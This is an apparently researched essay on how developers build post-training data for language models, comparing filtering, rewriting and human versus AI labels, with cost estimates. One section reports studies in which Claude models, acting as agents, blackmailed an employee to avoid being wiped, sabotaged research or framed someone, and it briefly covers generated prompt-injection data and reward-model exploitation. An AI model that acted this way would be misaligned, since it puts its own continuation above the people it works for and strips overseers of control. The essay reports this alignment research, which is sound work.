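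Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the recipe. They changed one step at a time, made 31,600 examples with each version, trained the same model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. Filtering questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's answers, worked better than the filters developers usually apply to pretraining data. Sampling up to 16 answers to each question also helped. But no method of filtering the answers, including model checks and majority votes, gave a significant improvement.

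This seems to conflict with the eigenvalue experiment of Feng and colleagues, where a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. The results probably differ because Feng and colleagues' generator was usually wrong, while Guha and colleagues used strong reasoning models as teachers. When most answers are right, a filter has less to remove. It may also remove the hardest questions, where even a failed attempt can contain useful reasoning.

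An older result also suggests that strict checks can discard too much. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared two ways of choosing a teacher model's solutions to multiple-choice questions about dates. An automatic filter kept every solution with the right final answer, including lucky guesses, while people picked only those with correct reasoning. Student models trained on the automatically filtered solutions did 5 to 11 per cent better, presumably because the filter left more examples.

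### Hard prompts, easy pairs and familiar answers

Difficulty appears to help in chat data too. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o personas, such as specialists in medicine or law, and had it write a demanding request for each. A model then wrote several answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best. This process, which is generate-and-filter throughout, yielded 30,000 demonstrations. On two popular chat benchmarks, Llama-3 8B trained on them beat Meta's own chat version, which was trained on over 10 million examples.

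To isolate the effect of difficulty, Yin and colleagues trained models on sets of 10,000 prompts with average difficulty ratings of 2.9, 3.6 and 7.4 out of 10. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22 to 24 to 31 per cent. Difficulty wasn't the only influence, since prompts written without personas were rated 3.1 but led to a win rate of only 14 per cent. PiKa's responses are also long, averaging about 1,300 tokens. The adjusted win rate corrects for long answers in the test, but it can't separate the benefit of hard prompts from the benefit of training on long, detailed responses.

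For preference comparisons, easier examples appear to work better. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) defines an easy pair as one with a large gap between the two responses' rewards, and assumes access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Training on easier pairs consistently worked better than training on harder ones, especially for small models, and the easiest 20 per cent often matched or beat the full dataset. This doesn't contradict PiKa's finding, because the prompt in an easy pair can be as hard as any in PiKa.

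Large score gaps also make human labels more reliable. Under the preference formula used in RLHF, people would choose the worse response about 45 per cent of the time if the scores differ by 0.2, but only about 5 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. In the boiler example, the honest sample 2 is easy to rank against sample 3, which has the false log entry, but much harder to rank against sample 6, which uses the phrase "routine adjustment". A developer who kept only easy pairs might improve the average result but discard the one comparison that teaches the model not to hide a fault in mild language.

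Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, picked answers by a property that depends on the model in training. Their method, GRAPE, collects answers $y_1, \dots, y_J$ to a prompt $x$ from several models and trains on the one that the target model finds most probable:

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{y_j} \; \pi_0(y_j \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the target model before fine-tuning. The idea is that unfamiliar answers force larger changes to the model and can damage what it learned in pretraining.

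Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, averaged 56.7 on reasoning tasks after training on the answers that GRAPE picked. It averaged 42.9 with answers from the strongest teacher, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and 39.4 with three times as many randomly chosen answers. Three other models showed smaller gains. Guha and colleagues also found that the better problem solver isn't always the better teacher, since QwQ-32B taught more effectively than DeepSeek-R1 despite lower scores. QwQ belongs to the same family as the student, so a closer fit between its answers and the student may be part of the reason.

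In the reasoning experiment, Zhang and colleagues first removed invalid answers, so they were mostly using probability to choose between acceptable solutions. But alignment data is often meant to change what a model would normally say. If the model usually helps with the false log entry, its most probable answer may be the one to avoid. Editing one of the model's own honest answers might be a good compromise, because it would keep much of the familiar wording and add what is missing, but none of these experiments tested that.

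### What "quality" means

These experiments use at least six different properties as marks of good data. The boiler request shows how far apart they are:

| Property | What a filter would keep | Result for the boiler request |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answers that pass a check | No answer key exists, so a judge has to decide |
| Difficulty | Prompts that models handle badly | May keep the request, but doesn't help choose an answer |
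| Length | The longest answers | Sample 4, with its four paragraphs on integrity |
| Style | Answers in a consistent, helpful tone | Could accept sample 6 as readily as sample 2 |
| Diversity | Examples unlike the others | Might keep sample 5, the plan to avoid a test |
| Fit | The answer the model finds most probable | Whatever the model already tends to say |

Studies of variety in training data can support opposite advice. Zhou and colleagues found that 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions trained a better model than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, though they note that the sources differ in other ways. When Xia and colleagues picked high-scoring examples from each of many clusters, instead of the highest scores overall, most methods gave better results. But Guha and colleagues got better results with questions from the best one or two sources than with a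 mixture of 8 or 16. Variety probably helps when the alternative is a narrow or lopsided set, and hurts when a developer has to add weak material to get it.

A finding that "quality beats quantity" is therefore of little use unless we know which property "quality" refers to. Selecting examples by accuracy ratings improved a noisy dataset in AlpaGasus, but filtering for correctness didn't help in OpenThoughts. Training on long responses beat training on LIMA, but a developer who used length to choose the boiler answer would train the model to lecture.

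### What the benchmarks measure

The strongest claims for small datasets come from chat benchmarks, where a person or a judge picks the better of two answers. Tests with right answers can give a different result for the same models:

| Comparison | Preferred answers | Test with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples against 1,000 maths examples (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 84.4% against 0.24%, on school maths problems | 14.7% against 46.5%, on the same problems |
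| AlpaGasus against all of Alpaca, 13-billion-parameter models (Chen and colleagues) | 63 wins and 33 losses in 160 human comparisons | 46.1 against 47.9 on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
| PiKa against Meta's chat model (Yin and colleagues) | 32.8% against 28.4%, adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 52.8% against 71.7% on school maths problems |

The first row is the most troubling, because GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's chatty answers on the same problems that the model mostly got wrong. On multi-step questions, though, GPT-4o usually favoured the model with the more accurate answers. The other rows are less stark. AlpaGasus did slightly better than Alpaca on three other benchmarks, and Yin and colleagues attribute PiKa's weak mathematics to a shortage of mathematical prompts. Still, a developer who looked only at chat preferences would have missed every loss in the right-hand column.

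Safety behaviour gets even less attention in these experiments. LIMA's training set includes 13 harmful or malicious requests, with careful answers that refuse at least part of the request and explain why. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it answered 80 per cent of them safely, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the user only implied the harm. One user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model advised on dosing the dog with an antihistamine.

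This test only covers whether the model goes along with someone else's bad idea. Like the chat and mathematics benchmarks, it gives the model nothing to gain by lying or breaking a rule. Kutasov and colleagues describe blackmail scenes in which the model does have something to gain, and they used tests of this kind to measure the effect of a 3-million-token advice dataset, about four times the size of LIMA.

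## Can filtered machine output replace human demonstrations and labels?

Models now write most training demonstrations, usually better than hired writers can at the same scale. Human preference labels have been harder to replace. A model judge costs far less than a human labeler and often gives the same label, but some developers still pay for human comparisons, and people still set the filtering criteria.

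### Llama 2 and the move from writing to judging

Meta still started with human writing for the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). The team found public instruction datasets too low in quality and variety, so it set aside millions of those examples and paid annotators to write both prompts and answers, which notably improved the results. The team stopped at 27,540 examples because it had found that tens of thousands were enough, though data from different vendors still led to markedly different models.

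Meta then compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the model trained on such answers. The samples were often competitive, so Meta moved more of its annotation effort to comparisons. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, roughly 50 for every written example.

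Meta's researchers gave two reasons why this worked. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained with SFT learns from their worst answers as well as their best. People can also recognise an answer that is better than anything they could write, so training on comparisons can make a model write better than its annotators. But the check behind the decision was thin, covering only 180 examples, and Meta gave no win rate. Comparisons are also limited by the quality of the answers the model generates. In 35 per cent of Meta's safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, so the annotator could only mark the less bad one.

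Much of the later training was generate-and-filter. In the early rounds, the team sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scored highest. For safety, the team also used prompt removal. It generated a new answer to a hostile request by adding an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained on that answer with the instruction removed. It kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original, because the instruction sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one.

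### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic had already replaced one kind of human label. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles and used them in two stages. The first stage worked like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone designed to draw out harm. Given the boiler request, it might write the false log entry.
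2. The model gets an instruction based on one of the principles, picked at random, and criticises its own answer. It might note that the entry hides a danger from the inspector.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for four revisions in all.
5. A pretrained model trains on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Here a model rewrites the answers and no filter rejects any, so even a prompt whose first answer was terrible can yield a usable example. Bai and colleagues ran this method on 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when asked to revise without one.

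In the second stage, selection, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model uses a principle to pick the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to each answer as the label, so a close call could count as 60–40 instead of a clear win. They mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model for reinforcement learning. In the boiler case, this stage might favour sample 2 over sample 6.

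Crowdworkers found the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. However, this wasn't a clean test of AI labels against human ones, because the models trained on human labels had a somewhat different goal from the one tested. The crowdworkers comparing the models had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The 
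older human labels came from workers who had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which often rewarded dodging.

The model from the first stage alone was still more harmful than the one trained on human labels, though it had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Too much reinforcement learning led to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to hostile prompts.

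### How current pipelines divide the work

Lambert dates the wider change to models of GPT-4's class, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 weren't reliable enough to write or check training data. Since then the work has split roughly as follows:

| Step | What models do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Expand seed examples, play personas | Supply real conversations and contest problems |
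| Demonstrations | Write nearly all the answers | Help with the hardest reasoning problems |
| Preference comparisons | Label many open datasets | Label comparisons that leading companies pay for |
| Evaluation | Score answers | Write benchmarks and settle the correct answers |

Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, is a good example because Ai2 published its data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe, lists 2.1 million examples in the SFT set, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 227,579 on tool use. Another 69 are "hardcoded" examples, presumably fixed answers to questions about the model itself.

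Olmo 3's preference pairs needed almost no human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs made by delta learning, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Delta learning pairs an answer with a deliberately worse one. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the gap in quality between the two matters more than the quality of either.

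Preference training on these pairs more than doubled the seven-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs raised the rate less than training only on the delta-learning pairs. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the labels share.

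NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline that is mostly generate-and-filter. For chat data, another company's model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. A model also played the user in longer conversations, following strategies that people had written, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. In mathematics, a judge compared solutions with known answers and kept 545,431 solutions. NVIDIA found that as its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it built a larger reward model.

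These pipelines also use rewriting. To make data on resisting hidden instructions in documents, NVIDIA had one model rewrite each attack until it worked on a second model, then kept only the successful attacks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using rewriting for pretraining data in Indian languages. A model translated English documents and scored each translation out of 100. The team sent translations that scored below 75 back for rewriting with a list of their errors, and kept them only if they then passed. The whole dataset came to 2.83 trillion tokens. People reviewed a sample to improve the prompts and checks.

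Lambert reports that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that NVIDIA has combined AI feedback with comparisons bought from the data company Scale AI. One possible reason is that human data gives finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. Developers also turn to people when the right answer depends on social norms. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains agents to handle personal information, had two to six people compare each pair of training responses, mark what each response leaked or left out, and explain their choice in writing. An AI judge could provide the same kinds of annotation, but the purpose was to learn what people consider a leak.

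### Human and AI labels compared

AI labels usually agree with human ones, but they are less reliable on close calls. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on grammar corrections. Three AI judges compared pairs of corrections, and four people then labelled 50 pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Among pairs where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4 per cent of the time for unanimous pairs and 57.9 per cent for split ones. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so a split vote added little, though the sample is small.

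AI judges also declare fewer ties than people do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had both groups compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3 per cent of comparisons and the original in 13.3 per cent, leaving about 23 per cent as ties. People preferred the trained model in 50.7 per cent and the original in 8.7 per cent, leaving about 41 per cent as ties. Both groups favoured the trained model, but a model trained on the judges' labels would learn from many differences that these people, who weren't experts, didn't notice or didn't mind.

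How well AI labels can replace human ones depends on how the developer asks for them and on the training method. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), AI labels agreed with human ones more often when the judge scored each answer separately than when it compared two answers directly. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced 50,000 original labels with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Human judges preferred the resulting model 76.2 per cent of the time when it was trained with IPO, a relative of DPO. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the probe's labels did worse than the originals. A finding that AI labels match human ones may therefore hold for one training method and not another.

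Human labels are also imperfect. Song points out that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code, which limits how much any model can learn from their labels.

A mixture may work better than either source alone. Lambert cites research in which the best results on a broad set of tests came from sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. One cheap way to find the hard ones is to look for disagreement between model judges. If three judges label 100,000 comparisons at a cent per label and disagree on a fifth of them, having people label those 20,000 at a dollar each brings the total cost to $23,000, compared with $100,000 for using human labels throughout. However, people never see the comparisons on which all the judges make the same mistake.

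### When one model does everything

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) used no outside labels in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, thousands of personas and had it write a request for each. The model then wrote two answers to each request and picked the better one, and they trained it on these choices.

Its length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1 to 69.2 per cent with 60,000 such pairs, and most of the gain came from the first 10,000. The same method raised a Llama model's win rate from 22.9 to 33.3 per cent. Average scores on six tests with right answers barely changed for either model, so the training didn't noticeably improve their knowledge or reasoning.

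The judge mattered much more than the generator:

| Answers written by | Answers judged by | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |

Gemma's judgments also had a higher win rate than those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model (74.0 against 68.5 per cent), but a slightly lower one after adjusting for length (70.3 against 71.5). Some of Gemma's apparent skill as a judge may therefore come from favouring long answers, which the benchmark's judge also favours.

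Yin and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three other AI judges and got similar results, but they had no human evaluation. Gemma had already been through Google's chat training, so the experiment shows that a trained chat model can score higher with AI judges by drawing on its existing habits, not that it could have acquired good values this way. None of the chat benchmarks tested whether the model would hide a fault from an inspector.

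### Checking against a source and repairing rejects

When a filter rejects a sample, the developer can discard it, try again or repair it. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*. They had three sizes of the Qwen3 model write questions and answers about 1,500 passages from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. They recorded the source passage for each example, then planted errors in about a fifth of the examples.

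One filter checked every claim in an answer against the source passage, and the other scored the answer's general quality without seeing the passage. With the largest generator and the strictest judge, the two filters together rejected 63 per cent of the examples, but only 18 per cent of all examples failed both. On a separate test set, the quality filter accepted only 14 per cent of the answers that their sources supported. Neither filter caught more than 42 per cent of the planted flawed instructions. A second filter thus helps most when it checks for something the first does not.

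The repair method depended on why an answer failed. If the answer contradicted its source, the system generated a new one with different settings or a stricter prompt. If its quality score was low, a model rewrote it using the judge's criticism. The alternative was to resample from the original prompt up to five times. For the largest generator, the final acceptance rate was 88.5 per cent with repair and 72.2 per cent with resampling. Across all three generators, repair produced 19,940 accepted examples, 42 per cent more than discarding every rejected answer did.

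Repair also appeared to catch 89 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 49 per cent for resampling. The 89 per cent presumably includes errors that repair caught and then fixed, since about a fifth of the examples contained planted errors but repair ultimately rejected only 11.5 per cent of examples.

The choice of generator affected the trained model much more than filtering did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured word overlap between the trained model's answers and reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.523 with the smallest generator and no filtering to 0.576 with the largest generator and both filters. Filtering alone added 0.016 with the smallest generator and 0.003 with each of the others. With the largest generator, the score was slightly lower after training on repaired data (0.559) than on unfiltered data (0.573), though differences this small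 may be noise. Most of the training runs used about 3,000 examples, so the experiment didn't test whether the extra examples from repair are worth having.

In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, the judge mattered more than the generator, probably because the kind of training was different. Training on demonstrations teaches a model to copy the generator's text, while training on comparisons teaches it the judge's choices. A developer making demonstrations should therefore improve the generator first, while one making comparisons should start with the judge. Both results should be applied to alignment data with some caution, since the boiler request has no source passage to check an answer against. The closest substitute is a written principle, and judging an answer against a principle is much harder than checking whether a contract contains a clause.

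### What the methods cost

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations and pays people $45 an hour. A person takes twenty minutes to write an example ($15), five to edit a draft ($3.75) and three to read one carefully ($2.25). Generating and judging a candidate costs 2 cents, and having a model draft, criticise and revise an answer costs 10 cents. The assumed acceptance rate of 37 per cent is roughly the strict judge's rate in the repair experiment.

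| Method | Making 10,000 examples | Reading 500 of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes each example | $150,000 | $1,125 | $151,125 |
| A person edits a generated draft | $37,700 | $1,125 | $38,825 |
| A model rewrites each draft | $1,000 | $1,125 | $2,125 |
| Generate-and-filter, 37% accepted | $540 | $1,125 | $1,665 |
| Generate-and-filter, 1% accepted | $20,000 | $1,125 | $21,125 |

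At these prices, human writing is cheaper only if the acceptance rate falls below 1 in 750. Before the audit, rewriting by a model costs nearly twice as much as filtering. The difference is only $460 for the whole dataset, so price is no reason to avoid rewriting if it gives better examples.

The audit is the largest cost in the two cheapest rows, and it can miss rare bad examples. Suppose 1 example in 1,000, or about ten in the dataset, teaches the model to hide faults in mild language. A random sample of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of missing them all. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one would require reading about 3,000 examples, which would cost around $6,700.

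An acceptance rate also includes the filter's mistakes. Take the earlier filter that passes 95 per cent of good samples and 5 per cent of bad ones, and suppose a person reads everything it keeps and removes what is still bad. The cost of each good example is then

$$\frac{c}{0.95\,g} + \frac{h}{s}$$

where $c$ is the price of a candidate, $g$ the share of the generator's samples that are good, $h$ the price of one careful reading and $s$ the good share of what the filter keeps.

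| Good samples from the generator | Generating | Reading | Cost per good example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $21.05 | $120.55 | $141.60 |
| 1 in 100 | $2.11 | $13.97 | $16.08 |
| 1 in 20 | $0.42 | $4.50 | $4.92 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.11 | $2.72 | $2.83 |

A human-written example with a second reader costs $17.25, about the same as generating and filtering when 1 sample in 100 is good. If fewer samples are good, human writing is cheaper. Such a low rate is plausible for alignment data, where the generator may rarely give the wanted answer. Raising the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5 would save about $13 per example, or $130,000 over the dataset, which would pay a specialist $200 an hour for 650 hours of work on the generator's instructions.

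## What did a direct comparison on an alignment failure show?

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared carefully written and filtered training data on a real alignment failure. They trained versions of Claude on different datasets and measured how often each version acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas. Training helped little when a filter only checked that the assistant in each example behaved well. Training removed most of the misbehaviour when a model also wrote the examples under ethical instructions or rewrote them to fit a statement of values.

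### The test

In one dilemma, the model works as an email agent, and its developer has given it a goal such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It could stop the wipe by threatening to expose him. The other two dilemmas offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from pursuing the goal.

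Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models behind them. Both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included any discussion of them. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues traced the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar agent role falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

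### Filtering for good conduct

One remedy was to train on dilemmas much like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and a judge kept only the transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. SFT on about 10,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Filtering with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this preference model, like Claude itself, had not learned well how an agent should behave in such situations.

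The gain may have been small partly because filtering changed the data so little. If the generator misbehaved about as often as Sonnet 4 did in the test, the filter removed 22 per cent of the transcripts, which shifts the data by only $\log_2(1/0.78)$, or 0.36 bits. The remaining transcripts mostly showed the model doing what it would have done anyway. The filter probably also removed more transcripts from the scenes where the model was most likely to misbehave, which were the ones where it most needed a good example.

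The next version used prompt removal. The researchers tried adding instructions about honesty, openness, deference to human decisions and several other values. The best instruction combined many of these and described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and argues openly against unjust rules, but leaves the final decision to people. After the same kind of filtering, data generated with this instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with about 85 million tokens.

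Since the filtered datasets all showed the assistant resisting temptation, the improvement must have come from something else in the answers. Two published excerpts suggest what. In one, sampled without an added instruction, an agent that inspects fishing boats could sabotage a rival AI. It spends most of its answer on its goals and the rival's flaws, then rules out sabotage in one sentence. In the other, sampled with the combined instruction, an agent could alter performance data to save itself. It explains that this would be falsification, then plans to object openly to the unfair measure and raise the matter through proper channels. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning, so these explanations were part of the visible answer.

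The number of examples doesn't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

A model trained on scenes close to the test may learn to handle those scenes and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could achieve it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The laundry owner who wants to get a faulty boiler past an inspector would be a suitable example.

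In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to relax a rule that requires human approval for any automated defence that could affect more than 10 per cent of the network. The rule exists because an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a new limit. It asks what caused the earlier failure, and suggests automating easily reversible measures while keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service.

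The pipeline for making these examples had six main steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Have Claude invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem. To get variety, Claude first lists relevant principles, then several kinds of prompt for each principle.
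3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it. It removes unnatural patterns, such as users who introduce themselves by name or give far more background than a real person would.
5. Sample a response under an added instruction that includes the relevant part of the constitution.
6. Show the conversation and that part of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the response to fit the constitution better.

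For the boiler request, step 5 might produce something like sample 2, which told the owner to repair the valve and be honest with the inspector. Step 6 would be the chance to add that the boiler is dangerous until the valve is repaired.

Just 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas close to the test. The researchers then left out one rewriting step at a time:

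| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered by a judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, best added instruction, filtered | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same method with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice, full pipeline | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, prompts not rewritten | Not given | 2% |
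| Advice, responses not rewritten | Not given | 19% |

Rewriting the prompts made no clear difference, since 2 per cent was within the margin of error. Almost all the improvement came from rewriting the responses. Without that step, the advice data barely improved on no extra training, even though the generator still had the constitution in its instructions. Prompt removal therefore worked well for dilemmas close to the test but did little for advice. This may be because examples close to the test can show the model directly what to do there, whereas advice to a user helps only if it makes the general principle clear.

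Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data, although it had itself misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. The researchers chose it over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour. A model can evidently write examples of better behaviour than its own if it has a written standard and a chance to revise.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran to look for misconduct in many other situations. Both models trained on dilemmas close to the test did worse. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test useless for detecting misbehavior, even though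 much of the misbehavior remains.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted the pipeline to Gemini 3 Flash, replacing the constitution with a short list of desired traits. It tested the model in four settings unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client pressed it to confirm delusions, and in another, an auditor adapted its pressure over five turns. Training on the rewritten conversations improved behaviour in all four settings, with little loss of ability. The team advises developers with small budgets to save their best model for critique and rewriting, because that model can produce a better answer by rewriting even a bad one than by making a single attempt itself. This advice is based on experience rather than a measured ablation, but it is consistent with Anthropic's result.

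Carefully revising each example can still miss faults in the set as a whole. The Google DeepMind team once trained a model on many conversations in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, and the model learned to ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?"

### What the comparison leaves open

None of the datasets had responses written by people, so the experiment can't show whether human authors would do better or worse than Claude. Human judgment came in mainly through the constitution, though Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models among its contributors. The published pipeline also includes detailed guidance on improving the prompts, with complaints that too many system prompts began with "You are" and that user messages were too long and tidy.

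The comparison also doesn't test authoring against filtering as complete alternatives, because the dilemmas sampled with added instructions went through a filter too. The results show that checking for good conduct was not enough, and that changing how the model wrote the answers added a great deal.

A stronger filter might have closed some of the gap. The judge behind the 15 per cent result only checked whether the assistant gave in to temptation. A judge given the constitution could have picked the best of several advice responses, but Kutasov and colleagues report no such test. Rewriting takes one more model call per example, which could instead generate a second candidate. By the earlier formula, choosing the better of two responses shifts the data by at most 0.19 nats, so a filter using the same number of model calls probably couldn't match the rewrites. Choosing among dozens of responses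 might come closer, if at least one of them explained the principle well.

The test is also narrow. It consists of three kinds of dilemma, and most of the models were small or medium-sized. Kutasov and colleagues note that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution without conversations, by training a pretrained model on documents about it and stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat training. A large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This result can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent from training on advice, because it covers only blackmail and the model started with much less safety training.

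To write many documents without repeating the same few ideas, Claude worked through five layers:

1. List about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Split each type into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This gives several thousand.
3. Draft several documents for each subtype in the same context window, which makes them more likely to differ from one another.
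4. Have a new instance of Claude review each draft against the constitution and rewrite it where necessary.
5. Score the results for consistency with the constitution and filter out the poor ones.

A shared introduction explains the purpose at every layer. It calls for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and forbids invented facts about the outside world. The drafting instructions also ban names that Claude overuses, such as Chen and Sarah. The first two layers provide variety and the fourth improves the writing, so the final filter has less to do than one that selects good documents from unplanned samples.

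Models recalled the constitution less accurately when Kutasov and colleagues trained them on questions and answers made from documents rather than on the documents themselves. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mostly from documents in pretraining, and that chat training mainly teaches them how to use what they know.

Stories can also include a character's reasons and inner thoughts. One set had about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, many of them about ordinary but difficult conversations in which characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

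Models that started with the documents stayed ahead through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. More varied reinforcement learning also helped. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat tasks made scores on the dilemmas improve faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

### Training data from a specification

Other developers also start from a written statement of how a model should behave, often called a specification. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that combines prompt removal with a filter. A reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes out its reasoning about the rules before it answers. A reward model, also given the rules, scores the results, and the best ones become demonstrations with the rules removed from the prompt. Training on these demonstrations is followed by reinforcement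 learning with the same reward model. The method doesn't require people to write or label the answers by hand.

The main difference from Anthropic's method is that the model trains on its private reasoning as well as its final answer. It learns to recall the rules and apply them to each case. In one published example, a user sends an encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. The model decodes it, works through the policy on helping with crimes and refuses.

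OpenAI reports that its o1 model, trained this way, did better on many safety tests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. It scored close to the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. But o1 also reasoned at greater length than the other models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the data.

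Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They added a stage between pretraining and SFT in which the model reads synthetic documents about its specification, which explain the wanted behaviour and the reasons for it. The model then trains on short conversations that follow the specification.

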